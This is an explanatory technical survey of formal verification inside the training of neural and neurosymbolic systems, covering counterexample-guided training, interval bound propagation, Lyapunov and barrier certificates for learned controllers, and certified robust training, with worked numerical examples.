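# Formal verification inside the training of neurosymbolic systems: methods, guarantees and limits

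## What does it mean to put a verifier inside the learning loop?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written requirement on every input it may receive. Engineers have long applied it to hand-written code. A neural network is also a program, but a training procedure produces it by adjusting its numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules, program code or a logical reasoner. Since about 2018, researchers have run verification while a network is still learning and used the results to steer the learning.

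### Networks, specifications and verifiers

A neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers, built out of many small operations. In the usual design, each node multiplies its inputs by constants called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through an activation function (Albarghouthi, 2021, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*). A very popular activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Training searches for weights that give a low loss, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are, such as the average squared distance between its predictions and the right answers. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the training program computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves each weight in the direction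 that reduces the loss: new weight = old weight − η × slope, where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

An ordinary loss measures a network's behaviour only on the training examples, while a specification covers every permitted input. Albarghouthi writes a specification as a precondition on the input and a postcondition that the output must meet whenever the precondition holds. Nobody can fully specify what it means to recognise a cat, so specifications for networks usually capture only part of what people want, for instance that a photograph keeps its label when it is made slightly brighter. A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition.

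A verifier is a program that tries to settle whether a specification holds. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem as deciding whether P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for all x, given a network f, a precondition P and a postcondition Q, and finding a counterexample if it does not. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question in its scope. A sound but incomplete verifier may stop without an answer, and fast ones often do. Complete verifiers are limited by running time instead, since the problem is NP-complete even for simple properties of ReLU networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Konstantin Kaulen, 2026) reports that 2,994 of 60,000 checks exceeded a 1,000-second limit, on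 networks trained with the aim of making them provable.

Verification checks a system only against the written requirement. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations of Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) separates it from validation, which checks whether the system does what people wanted.

### A controller inside a program

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) gives a compact example of a neurosymbolic system. A car drives along a straight road 6 units wide while a cross-wind pushes it sideways. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25, and the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step. A small neural network reads the current and previous measurements and outputs a change in sideways velocity. Ordinary code describes how wind and velocity move the car and how the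 sensor reading depends on the car's position. The requirement is that the car never leaves the road.

That requirement concerns the whole system over any number of time steps, and a network verifier cannot check it directly. Daggitt and colleagues therefore split the proof. In Agda, a language for writing machine-checked proofs, they show that the car stays on the road provided the controller f obeys one rule. For a current reading x and a previous reading y, both between −3.25 and 3.25, the rule is

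|f(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

The numbers follow from the car's equations. If the car kept drifting as it did in the last step, its next reading would be 2x − y, and the controller's output shifts that position. The rule keeps the shifted position within 1.25 of the centre line. Sensor errors can add at most 0.75 (twice 0.25 for the current reading and once for the previous one), and a change in the wind can add at most 1. The total stays below 3, which is half the width of the road. The rule is a statement about the network alone, so a network verifier can try to prove it.

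A controller trained on data may well break the rule. Daggitt and colleagues say that conventional software is usually more or less correct by the time anyone verifies it, whereas networks often fail to learn such a property from data alone. They conclude that the property must also influence training.

### Checking once, or feeding the result back

The simplest arrangement is to train a network, freeze its weights and then run a verifier. Cordeiro and colleagues describe current practice as two parallel pipelines, one for training and one for verification, with weak links between them. They note that even for simple robustness properties, the training objective has turned out to differ from the property being verified. If the check fails, the engineer gets a counterexample or an "unknown" result, but the procedure does not use it.

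Putting the verifier inside the learning loop means that the result of the check changes the next weights. Daggitt and colleagues give one reason to do this. Albarghouthi adds a second, which is easier to overlook. A network can satisfy its specification and still go unproved because the verifier's approximations are too coarse for that network. Training with the verifier in the loop can steer the weights towards networks that it can prove correct.

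A system may also contain a verifier outside the learning loop. Renkhoff and colleagues describe a shield, a component that checks each action a learned controller proposes and replaces the unsafe ones. The check is part of the learning only if the controller receives a signal when the shield replaces an action; otherwise the controller is supervised but learns nothing from the replacements.

*Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution* (Yang and Chaudhuri, 2022) writes the aim as a constrained optimisation problem, which is to choose weights θ that minimise a data loss Q(θ) subject to C(θ) ≤ 0. C(θ) is the amount of unsafe behaviour in the worst permitted case, and it is zero exactly when every permitted run is safe. In practice, training minimises a combined loss Q(θ) + λC(θ), where λ sets the weight on unsafe behaviour. Finding the true worst case at every training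 step usually takes too much computation, so each method replaces C with something easier to compute, and the methods differ mainly in what they use instead.

### One weight, three signals

A network with a single adjustable weight w is enough to show the choices:

y = ReLU(x + 1) − w·ReLU(x).

The input x lies between 0 and 1, and the specification requires y to be at least 0.5. On this range neither x + 1 nor x is negative, so the ReLUs change nothing and the formula reduces to y = 1 + (1 − w)x. This is a straight line from 1 (at x = 0) to 2 − w (at x = 1), so its lowest value is at one of these ends. The value 1 already meets the specification, so the specification holds exactly when 2 − w is at least 0.5, that is, when w is at most 1.5.

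Suppose training on data gives w = 2. Then y = 1 − x, and the rule fails for every x above 0.5. A complete verifier can return the **counterexample** x = 1, where y = 0. The training program adds this point to its data with a penalty of max(0, 0.5 − y), which at x = 1 equals max(0, w − 1.5). The slope of the penalty is 1, so with a learning rate of 0.1 and no other loss, five steps lower w from 2 to 1.5. The verifier then runs again and proves the rule.

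The second run matters because repairing one counterexample can leave others. At w = 2 the verifier might equally have returned x = 0.6, where y = 0.4. The penalty at that point vanishes once w falls to about 1.83, but the output at x = 1 is then still only 0.17. This method therefore trains, searches for a counterexample, adds any it finds, and repeats.

The training program can also work with **bounds**. Interval bound propagation (IBP) pushes the whole input range through the network at once and tracks a lower and an upper limit for every quantity. Here ReLU(x + 1) lies between 1 and 2, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and for non-negative w the product w·ReLU(x) lies between 0 and w. Subtracting the largest possible second term from the smallest possible first term gives a lower bound of 1 − w on the output. This bound proves the rule only if 1 − w is at least 0.5, which means w can be at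 most 0.5. Every network with w above 0.5 and up to 1.5 also satisfies the rule, but interval bounds cannot prove it.

The gap arises because the calculation uses x = 0 in the first term and x = 1 in the second, although x cannot have both values at once. Interval arithmetic does not track that the two terms depend on the same x. Albarghouthi shows the same effect in a network that computes x − x. The output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1.

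A bound is still useful in training because it has a slope. Penalising max(0, w − 0.5) pushes w down until the proof succeeds, and computing the proof takes little more work than running the network. But the penalty also lowers w when it is already safe. If the data fit best at w = 1.2, training on the bound gives up some of that fit to obtain a proof, even though a more precise verifier could have proved safety at 1.2.

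A **rule loss** takes the least computation of the three signals. The training program translates the specification into a penalty, again max(0, 0.5 − y), and evaluates it at whatever inputs it has. If the only input is x = 0.2, the output at w = 2 is 0.8, so the penalty and its slope are both zero and w does not change. The penalty at x = 0.2 remains zero for every w up to 3.5. The same formula repaired the network earlier because the training program evaluated it at the counterexample x = 1 instead.

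| w | Lowest true output | Does the rule hold? | Interval lower bound | Do intervals prove it? | Rule loss at x = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | yes | 0.6 | yes | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | yes | −0.2 | no | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | no | −1 | no | 0 |

Yang and Chaudhuri point out the same danger in larger programs, where a sampled estimate of the safety loss can be too low because the samples missed a rare unsafe path. More generally, training a network to minimise a loss that mixes data and constraints does not guarantee that the constraints hold, as Belle, Benedikt and colleagues note in *Logic and Neural Networks*, the report of a 2025 research seminar. Cordeiro and colleagues accordingly rank rule losses as the weakest form of training for a property, below IBP and related methods. They also note that rule losses can express a wide range of logical rules, whereas the stronger methods have so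 far been limited in the properties they can handle.

### What a guarantee can be about

A claim that a trained system is "verified" is incomplete without a statement of what the proof covers. The one-weight network allows at least four different claims.

Most research seeks guarantees about the final network. Training stops, say at w = 1.4, and a complete verifier proves that the output is at least 0.5 for every x between 0 and 1. The proof covers only those final weights, so it no longer applies if the network is retrained. It does not depend on the values training passed through, such as w = 2, or on the training signal. A network trained on a rule loss can pass the final check while one trained on counterexamples fails it.

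If a system acts while it learns, the claim must cover every version reached during training. A robot that tries out movements can injure someone on the first day of training, and a proof about its final controller would not prevent that. In the example, the training program could start at w = 1 and shorten any step that would carry w past 1.5. Another option is to add a shield, so that the learner and shield together stay within the rules even when the learned part is faulty. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, stress that a shield can prevent unsafe exploration in this way, and that its guarantee depends on assumptions about perception and the environment.

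A guarantee can also cover each output individually. Suppose the network stays at w = 2 and a checker tests each output before release. For x = 0.2, the output 0.8 passes. For x = 1, the output 0 fails, and the checker withholds it or substitutes 0.5. Every released output satisfies the rule, although the network itself does not. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) cites AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system in which a neural network searches for mathematical proofs and Lean, a proof checker, guarantees their correctness. The guarantee covers each finished proof but does not ensure that the network will find a proof of the next theorem, and how the network chooses its steps remains opaque. Marra and colleagues distinguish more generally between encouraging compliance, through rewards and penalties, and enforcing it, which requires an explicit check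 on the system's outputs.

The remaining kind of claim is that a given training procedure, from a given start, will end in a network that meets the specification. For the penalty at x = 1, the proof takes one line. Each step lowers w by the learning rate as long as w exceeds 1.5, so from any starting point the run reaches a safe weight after finitely many steps. With the penalty at x = 0.2, this claim is false because a run that starts at w = 2 never moves. The proof for x = 1 also fails if a data loss that pulls w upwards is added. Few such results exist for realistic networks. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a machine-checked proof of convergence for a single-layer perceptron, one of the simplest networks. Albarghouthi raises the related question of whether a small corruption of the training data can change what the procedure learns. In his example, an attacker adds a harmless line such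 as print("LOL") to some of the safe programs in a malware detector's training set, so that the detector learns to treat the line as a sign of safety. Researchers had begun to prove resistance to such corruption, but for simple models.

### Where the idea came from

Machine learning and formal verification both go back to Alan Turing, who described trainable "unorganized machines" in 1948 and proved a small factorial program correct in 1949, as Albarghouthi recounts. Serious work on combining them began only around 2017. Before then, dedicated tools could verify networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so a naive search over n of them may face 2ⁿ cases; Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two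 cases only when necessary. Katz and colleagues tried it on 45 prototype networks of 300 ReLUs each, built for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft. They proved, for instance, that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and on a collision course. In 2018 two research groups brought interval-style bounds into the training loop. An annual competition for network verifiers has run since 2020.

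Similar loops existed earlier in formal methods. Ganesh, Seshia and Jha (2023), in *Machine learning and logic*, use the phrase "corrective feedback loops" for procedures in which one process proposes a candidate and another checks it and sends back a correction. In counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, for example, a synthesiser proposes a program, a verifier looks for an input on which the program fails, and the synthesiser uses that input to try again. Modern solvers for logical formulas work in a similar way: when a partial assignment leads to a contradiction, the solver derives a new clause that rules out the same mistake from then on. Gradient descent does not guarantee that a mistake stays corrected, because it changes every weight a little in response to a correction, and a later update on other data can undo the repair.

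## What happens when a verifier's counterexamples become training data?

The loop that repaired the one-weight network is called counterexample-guided training. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) use a typical version in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*. They train until the loss on all sampled points is zero. A verifier then searches the whole permitted region for a counterexample. If it finds one, the training program samples several nearby points, adds them to the data and retrains. The loop stops when the verifier proves that no counterexample is left.

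The neighbours matter because a network can correct its output at one point and still fail right beside it. Mandal and colleagues add them so that the network learns smooth behaviour around the counterexample instead of overfitting to a single input. The neighbours need no labels, since the training program can calculate the penalty for breaking the specification at any point. They also give each counterexample more weight in a large dataset. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) starts from 30,000 pairs of states and adds 20 randomly shifted variants of each counterexample, because one new point would hardly change the average loss. Its loops took 2 iterations for a platoon of vehicles, 3 for a drone formation and 6 for a set of small power grids.

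### When finding nothing is a proof

The stopping rule depends on the kind of search. When a sound and complete verifier finds no counterexample, this proves that none exists. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the slope of the violation towards a bad input, can get stuck and miss bad inputs, so finding none is not a proof. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, call such a search a falsifier.

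Simulation has the same weakness. Mandal and colleagues tested several spacecraft controllers on 4,000 random simulated trajectories each. One with two hidden layers of 64 nodes docked every time and never broke the speed limit. But the starting positions form a continuous region, so an unsafe one could still lie between any two they tested. A smaller controller, with two layers of 32 nodes, also docked every time but obeyed the speed limit in only 5% of the runs.

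Falsifiers are still useful inside the loop because they are fast. Boetius and colleagues repaired a network that classifies handwritten digits by running PGD first and calling the verifier only when PGD found no more counterexamples. PGD was about ten times faster than the verifier and sometimes found worse violations. The verifier usually had to run more than once because it found counterexamples that PGD had missed. If an incomplete verifier returns "unknown", the training program has neither a proof nor a new point to train on.

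### Certificates for learned controllers

Much of the work on this loop concerns controllers, whose requirements cover unlimited time. A verifier could chain one copy of the network for every time step, but the problem soon becomes too large. The spacecraft controllers that docked reliably needed at least 50 steps on average. A certificate avoids the chain by reducing a claim about the whole future to conditions on single steps. It is a second function, V, that assigns a number to every state of the system.

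A Lyapunov function is a certificate of stability, meaning that the system settles at a chosen rest state x\*. It works like a measure of energy that keeps running down. Let g(x) be the state that follows x when the controller acts. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on a widely used verifier, give the conditions as

V(x\*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x,

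V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x other than x\*.

If g(x) = x/2, each step halves the state and cuts V(x) = x² to a quarter of its previous value, so V meets both conditions at x\* = 0.

A barrier function is a certificate of safety. For a system that moves continuously, with f(x) giving the direction and speed of motion at x, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, state three conditions on a function B:

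B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state,

B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state,

∇B(x)·f(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

The expression ∇B(x)·f(x) is the rate at which B changes as the system moves. To get from a starting state to an unsafe one, the system would have to cross B = 0 with B increasing, but the third condition requires B to decrease there. The states with B ≤ 0 therefore form an inductive invariant, a set that contains every starting state and no unsafe one, and that the system cannot leave.

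Finding a suitable V or B by hand is difficult, so researchers train a neural network to represent it. A counterexample is then a state where one of the conditions fails, for instance where V increases. This can happen even when the controller steers the system well, because the candidate V may be the wrong function. Training can remove the violation by changing V, the controller or both.

### Docking a spacecraft

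Mandal and colleagues trained a controller and its certificate together. A small spacecraft has to reach a larger one, in two dimensions, without exceeding a speed limit that tightens as the two get closer. The state consists of two coordinates and two velocities, and the controller sets a thrust of up to 1 newton in each direction on a craft of 12 kilograms. The task combines safety with eventual arrival, so the certificate combines a barrier with a Lyapunov function. For fixed numbers α > β and ε > 0, it must satisfy

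V(x) ≤ β for every starting state,

V(x) − V(g(x)) ≥ ε for every x outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β,

V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state.

V starts at or below β and falls by at least ε at every step until the craft reaches the goal, so V never rises to α and the craft never enters an unsafe state. V also has a lowest value, so it cannot keep falling forever, and the craft must reach the goal. The bound on the arrival time is very loose. Mandal and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁷, which allows ten million steps for each unit V can fall, whereas simulated flights took about 50 steps.

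Mandal and colleagues used a controller with two hidden layers of 20 nodes and a certificate with two hidden layers of 30, the smallest networks for which the loop finished in reasonable time. Their verifier, Marabou, is sound and complete for networks of this type. They ran five trials for each starting region, with a limit of 12 hours per trial. With the certificate in its plain form, only one trial across all the regions succeeded. It was on the smallest region, where each coordinate starts between −1 and 1.

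Two changes made the loop practical. The first was to set V with ordinary code inside the goal and the unsafe region, which leaves the network less to learn and the verifier less to check. All five trials then succeeded for coordinates between −2 and 2, in about two hours on average, and two of five succeeded between −3 and 3. Larger regions still timed out. The second change was to build a chain of controllers. The first controller brings the craft to the goal from a small region, the next brings it into that region from a larger one, and so on. Each controller has its own certificate.

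A chain of five controllers covered coordinates between −11 and 11. All five trials for the last controller succeeded, taking between one and five rounds of the loop, 2.6 on average. The fastest successful trials at each stage took a little over 5.7 hours in total. This total excludes the slower trials and the three that timed out at the first stage.

A more recent loop, in *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026), relies on the geometry of ReLU networks. Such a network divides the state space into flat-sided regions and is a linear function plus a constant on each. The verifier therefore only has to check the corners of each region to show that V is positive. To check that V decreases, it can treat the slope of V as constant within each region and deal only with the equations of motion, splitting the region further where necessary.

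In one demonstration, a candidate Lyapunov function with 8 nodes divided a square into 16 regions. The system was stable, but the candidate broke a condition in ten regions, and the verifier returned counterexamples for all ten at once. Yarbrough and colleagues also proved that checking a Lyapunov function of this type is co-NP-complete. A given counterexample is easy to confirm, but no known method can always establish quickly that none exists.

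### The quadrotor comparison

A controller without counterexamples can still be slow to verify. Li and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of counterexample-guided training, along with its need for carefully designed starting weights. They recommend training on the verifier's guaranteed bounds instead. For a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) moving in a vertical plane, they say this can produce a model that is 5 times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples, but they give this figure without the running times behind it.

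*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller comparison. Its baseline is the controller from *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), which was trained on counterexamples that PGD found. In the harder of two versions of the task, the controller has to estimate the drone's state from distance measurements. The table shows how long the final verification took.

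| Quadrotor task | Trained on counterexamples | Trained on bounds | Trained on bounds, reusing subregions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact state known | 1.1 hours | 144 seconds | 49 seconds |
| State estimated from measurements | 8.9 hours | over 12 hours (timed out) | 0.8 hours |

To get tight bounds, Shi and colleagues split the state space into millions of small boxes during training. In the last column, the verifier starts from those boxes instead of splitting the state space again from scratch. Without them, the bound-trained controller took longer to verify on the harder task than the controller trained on counterexamples.

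It also had to verify a much larger region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the proof guarantees that the drone settles. The region was 164 times larger on the harder task and 16 times larger on the easier one. Such comparisons should include the region's size, because training can remove counterexamples by shrinking the region. The Lyapunov condition applies only to states where V is below a threshold, so a network can satisfy it almost trivially by making V large nearly everywhere. Shi and colleagues add a separate loss term to keep the region large.

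The speed-up was about 27 times on the easier task, or 80 with reused boxes, and 11 on the harder task with reused boxes. These ratios agree with the tutorial in direction, but none equals 5, and their size clearly depends on the task and on how the verifier starts. According to Shi and colleagues, the gain arises because training on individual points does nothing to tighten the verifier's bounds. Their loss still uses counterexamples through a PGD term, which quickly removes the obvious violations, while the bounds make the result provable.

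### Trainify: refining the states instead of the data

A counterexample can also change which states the network can distinguish. Trainify, a 2022 tool, works this way for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from rewards. It divides the state space into boxes and gives the network the limits of the current box instead of the exact state, so the network chooses the same action everywhere in a box.

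This turns an infinite set of states into a finite graph. For each box, Trainify takes the network's action, computes a range that contains every state the action can lead to, and draws an arrow to each box that overlaps the range. A model checker, a program that searches such graphs exhaustively, then tests whether the graph meets the requirement. If the requirement fails at some box, Trainify cuts the box in two and resumes training.

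In one example, a car has to reach a hilltop at position 0.45. Suppose the check fails for the box with positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02. Trainify splits it into two boxes, with positions from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 0.2, so the controller can act differently in each. Trainify doesn't split the velocity range because the requirement concerns only position. Halving all n dimensions would turn each failing box into 2ⁿ new ones.

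Some of these counterexamples are false alarms, because the enclosing ranges include states the car can never reach. Trainify splits the box anyway. This takes extra rounds, but smaller boxes give tighter ranges, and the false alarms tend to disappear.

On six standard control tasks, every controller that Trainify produced passed its checks, with rewards close to those of ordinary training. Verisig 2.0, a separate verifier, proved only 8 of 16 cases for ordinarily trained controllers, though the comparison is uneven because Verisig does not support several of the requirements. Trainify's check uses only one action per box, so it is unaffected by the size of the network, but the number of boxes limits the method to systems with few dimensions. A rival method in *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) needed fewer training steps than Trainify on most tasks, although it took more total training time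 than ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Must the loop end?

People who run these loops set a time limit. Mandal and colleagues stop after 12 hours, and *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) counts a run as unsuccessful if it reaches a maximum time. Boetius and colleagues partly answered the mathematical question of whether the loop would always finish without a limit.

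Counterexample-guided repair is an idealised version of training on a verifier's counterexamples. It keeps every counterexample found so far as a strict constraint. In each round, it chooses the weights that minimise an objective, such as the training loss, among all weights that satisfy the specification at the stored points. The verifier then returns the worst remaining violation, and the loop stops if there is none. If the loop stops, the final weights minimise the objective subject to the full specification.

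For linear models, the loop must end if the permitted inputs form a bounded region with flat sides and the requirement is also linear. The worst violation of a linear requirement always lies at a corner of the region, and there are finitely many corners, so the verifier eventually returns one that is already in the store. The current weights satisfy the specification at that corner, and that corner is the worst case, so they satisfy it throughout the region. The same argument covers a single ReLU node, because its output only rises or only falls along each input. It does not extend to whole networks, because their worst input can lie anywhere inside the region and can move whenever the weights change.

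With unbounded inputs, the loop can run for ever. In one of their examples, a single weight θ must satisfy

ReLU(θ − x) + ReLU(−θ) ≥ 1 for every real number x.

The value θ = −1 works, because the second term alone is then 1. But the loop minimises ReLU(−θ), which is lowest when θ is not negative, so it starts with such a value. Suppose it starts at θ = 1. The verifier can return x = 1, where the left side is 0. To fix this while keeping ReLU(−θ) at its minimum, the loop raises θ to at least 2, and the verifier can then return x = 2. If this continues, θ and x grow without limit, and θ moves further from the solution at −1.

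If a verifier returns any counterexample rather than the worst one, the repair loop can run forever, even for a linear model on a bounded range. Suppose the goal is to find the smallest θ such that θ − x ≥ 0 for all x between 0 and 1. A verifier that returns the worst case, x = 1, leads to the answer, θ = 1, in one repair. Another verifier might return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, continuing towards 1/2. Each is a genuine counterexample, but each repair raises θ only far enough to cover it, so θ approaches 1/2 and never reaches 1.

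| Model | Permitted inputs | Counterexample returned | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Bounded, flat sides | Worst | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid node | Box | Worst, at a corner | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | Worst | Boetius and colleagues left this open |
| Neural network | Unbounded | Worst | No |
| Any, even linear | Bounded | Any | No |

The open row matters most because the usual specifications for networks have bounded inputs. The last row could be a problem in practice because most available verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find. Boetius and colleagues tested this on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, digit recognition and other tasks, and found no practical disadvantage to stopping early. Searching for the worst case often took fewer rounds, but each search took longer, and on the larger networks the first-counterexample verifier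 was usually faster overall.

Part of the reason may be that real training rarely stops exactly at the boundary. If every repair in the last example pushed θ at least 0.01 past the counterexample, θ would rise by more than 0.01 per round and the loop would end within 100 rounds. Mandal and colleagues build such margins into their losses, but for a whole network a margin does not establish whether the loop will end.

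The theorems also assume that each round finds weights satisfying every stored constraint, but gradient descent may fail to find them. In the example with unbounded inputs, the penalty is flat around the worst counterexamples, so its slope gives no direction for moving θ.

### Repairs that undo each other

Successfully repairing one counterexample can create a violation somewhere else. Suppose y = 0.2 + w·x must never be negative for x between −1 and 1, which holds exactly when w is between −0.2 and 0.2. At w = −0.5, the verifier returns x = 1, where y = −0.3. The penalty max(0, −y) has slope −1 with respect to w there, so a gradient step with a learning rate of 1 moves w to 0.5. That repairs x = 1 but gives y = −0.3 at x = −1. A second step to repair x = −1 moves w back to −0.5.

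Keeping old counterexamples in the data, as Yarbrough and colleagues do, is not enough in this example. With both points in the data, w still jumps between −0.5 and 0.5 because every step is too long. With a learning rate of 0.1, three steps take w from −0.5 to −0.2, where both points satisfy the rule. Mandal and colleagues retrain at a fiftieth of their original learning rate, mainly to avoid overfitting to the counterexamples. The 2025 work on barrier functions starts each round from the previous weights, which also keeps changes small if the repair is small.

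Counterexample-guided repair goes further by treating stored counterexamples as strict constraints, which no later round may violate. New violations can still appear elsewhere. For linear models, Boetius and colleagues prevent this by imposing constraints at every corner of the input region from the start, which makes the loop unnecessary. They tested this on small linear models that predict a record's position in a database. Under the stricter of two error limits, 72% of the models met their specification, compared with 58% and 30% for two methods that add counterexamples one by one.

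A network has no such short list of points, but training can cover its whole input region with boxes. Shi and colleagues' bound-based method does this and computes a bound for every box throughout training. They note that further training may introduce new counterexamples in boxes that had already passed. Such a box then contributes to the loss again, and the training program splits it. For the quadrotor with a known state, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to about 29 million. At the end of training, 95.6% of the boxes passed without further splitting, and the verifier proved the rest by splitting them again.

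## How do guaranteed output bounds become a training loss?

The quadrotor controllers that verified fastest came from certified training, which uses a loss computed from a verifier's output bounds. Researchers developed this technique mainly for image classifiers, and most of the measurements come from those classifiers. A classifier f with weights θ gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest score. The usual specification is that f must still pick the correct class y for an image x when each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by at most the perturbation radius ε. With ε = 8/255, a pixel may change by up to 8 steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

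Training for this specification is a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x′), y) ].

The inner maximum is the loss at the worst permitted version of the image. The outer minimum looks for weights that keep even that loss low. L is normally the cross-entropy loss. For each wrong class i, let the margin mᵢ be the score of the correct class minus the score of class i. Then

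L = log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. The loss falls as any margin grows, and the classifier is robust at x if every margin stays above zero for every permitted x′.

### One estimate from below, one from above

Finding the inner maximum exactly is as hard as complete verification, so training uses estimates. PGD gives an underestimate, because every point it finds is a permitted image and the loss there cannot exceed the true maximum. Adversarial training minimises this loss, called the adversarial loss.

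The underestimate can hide real failures. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that a small network still classified as an eight after 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starts. An exhaustive search found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a two.

Adversarially trained networks are also very hard to verify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trained one on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unmodified test images, was 88.23%. At ε = 2/255, it withstood AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, on 73.26% of the test images. A verifier given 600 seconds per image proved robustness for only 1.2% of the first 500, so for most images neither the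 attack nor the proof succeeded.

A verifier's bounds err in the other direction. Suppose the verifier guarantees a lower limit for each margin. Since L falls as margins grow, putting these lower limits into L gives a number at least as large as the true worst-case loss. This number is the verified loss:

adversarial loss ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ verified loss.

If the verified loss is low enough, it proves the image robust.

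### Interval bounds through two neurons

IBP, the interval method from the one-weight example, is the cheapest way to get such limits. Take a layer that computes Wz + b, where each input zⱼ lies within a radius rⱼ of a centre μⱼ. Write z = μ + d, with each dⱼ between −rⱼ and rⱼ. The output is then (Wμ + b) + Wd. Entry i of Wd is the sum of the terms wᵢⱼdⱼ, and it is largest when every dⱼ has the sign of its weight and its full size rⱼ. The sum then equals Σ|wᵢⱼ|rⱼ. So the output interval has

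centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is W with every entry made positive. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it maps the interval from l to u onto the interval from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u).

Consider an image with two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, and let ε = 0.1. Two hidden neurons compute

h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.7,

and ReLU turns them into a₁ and a₂. The score for "cat", the correct class, is 2a₁ + a₂, and the score for "dog" is a₁ + 2a₂. On the unmodified image, a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1, so cat wins by 0.9 to 0.6.

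The centres of h₁ and h₂ are 0.4 and 0.1. Both radii are 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, because the minus sign in h₁ doesn't affect |W|. So h₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and h₂ between −0.1 and 0.3. After ReLU, a₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and a₂ between 0 and 0.3.

The lowest possible cat score is now 0.4 and the highest possible dog score is 1.2, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.8. Gowal and colleagues get a tighter bound by merging the last layer with the comparison. Cat minus dog is then a₁ − a₂, which is at least 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. This bound is still negative, so IBP fails to prove the image robust, and the verified loss is log(1 + e^0.1) = 0.744.

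It is nevertheless robust. Where h₂ is positive, the margin equals 0.7 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.1 because x₂ is at most 0.3. Elsewhere a₂ is zero and the margin is at least 0.2. The first pixel raises both neurons equally, so its effect cancels out, but interval bounds again do not capture this.

Training on the verified loss changes the weights until the intervals suffice to prove robustness. For instance, lowering the constant in h₂ from −0.7 to −0.9 reduces the upper limit of a₂ from 0.3 to 0.1. The margin is then at least 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and IBP proves the image robust.

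### DiffAI and the interval loss

*Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) introduced this kind of training under the name DiffAI. Abstract interpretation computes with whole sets of values at once, so that the result is guaranteed to contain every value the system can produce. DiffAI's loss is an upper bound on how badly any permitted input could violate the specification.

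DiffAI offers several kinds of set, which trade speed against precision. A zonotope records which input each piece of uncertainty came from, so it can account for x₁ affecting both neurons in the example. In *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019), Mirman, Singh and Vechev extended DiffAI to let users combine losses on sets with losses on single points. They trained provably robust networks as large as ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image classifier, whereas the earliest attempts at provable training had stopped at two convolutional layers. Other researchers later extended this kind of training to programs that contain a network.

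Gowal and colleagues used intervals alone and put their effort into the training procedure. Their loss is

κ × clean loss + (1 − κ) × verified loss,

where the clean loss is L on the unmodified image. Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 this phase lasted for 5,000 of 100,000 steps. Over the next 50,000 steps, ε rose steadily to 10% above the target radius while κ fell to 0.5 or 0, whichever worked better.

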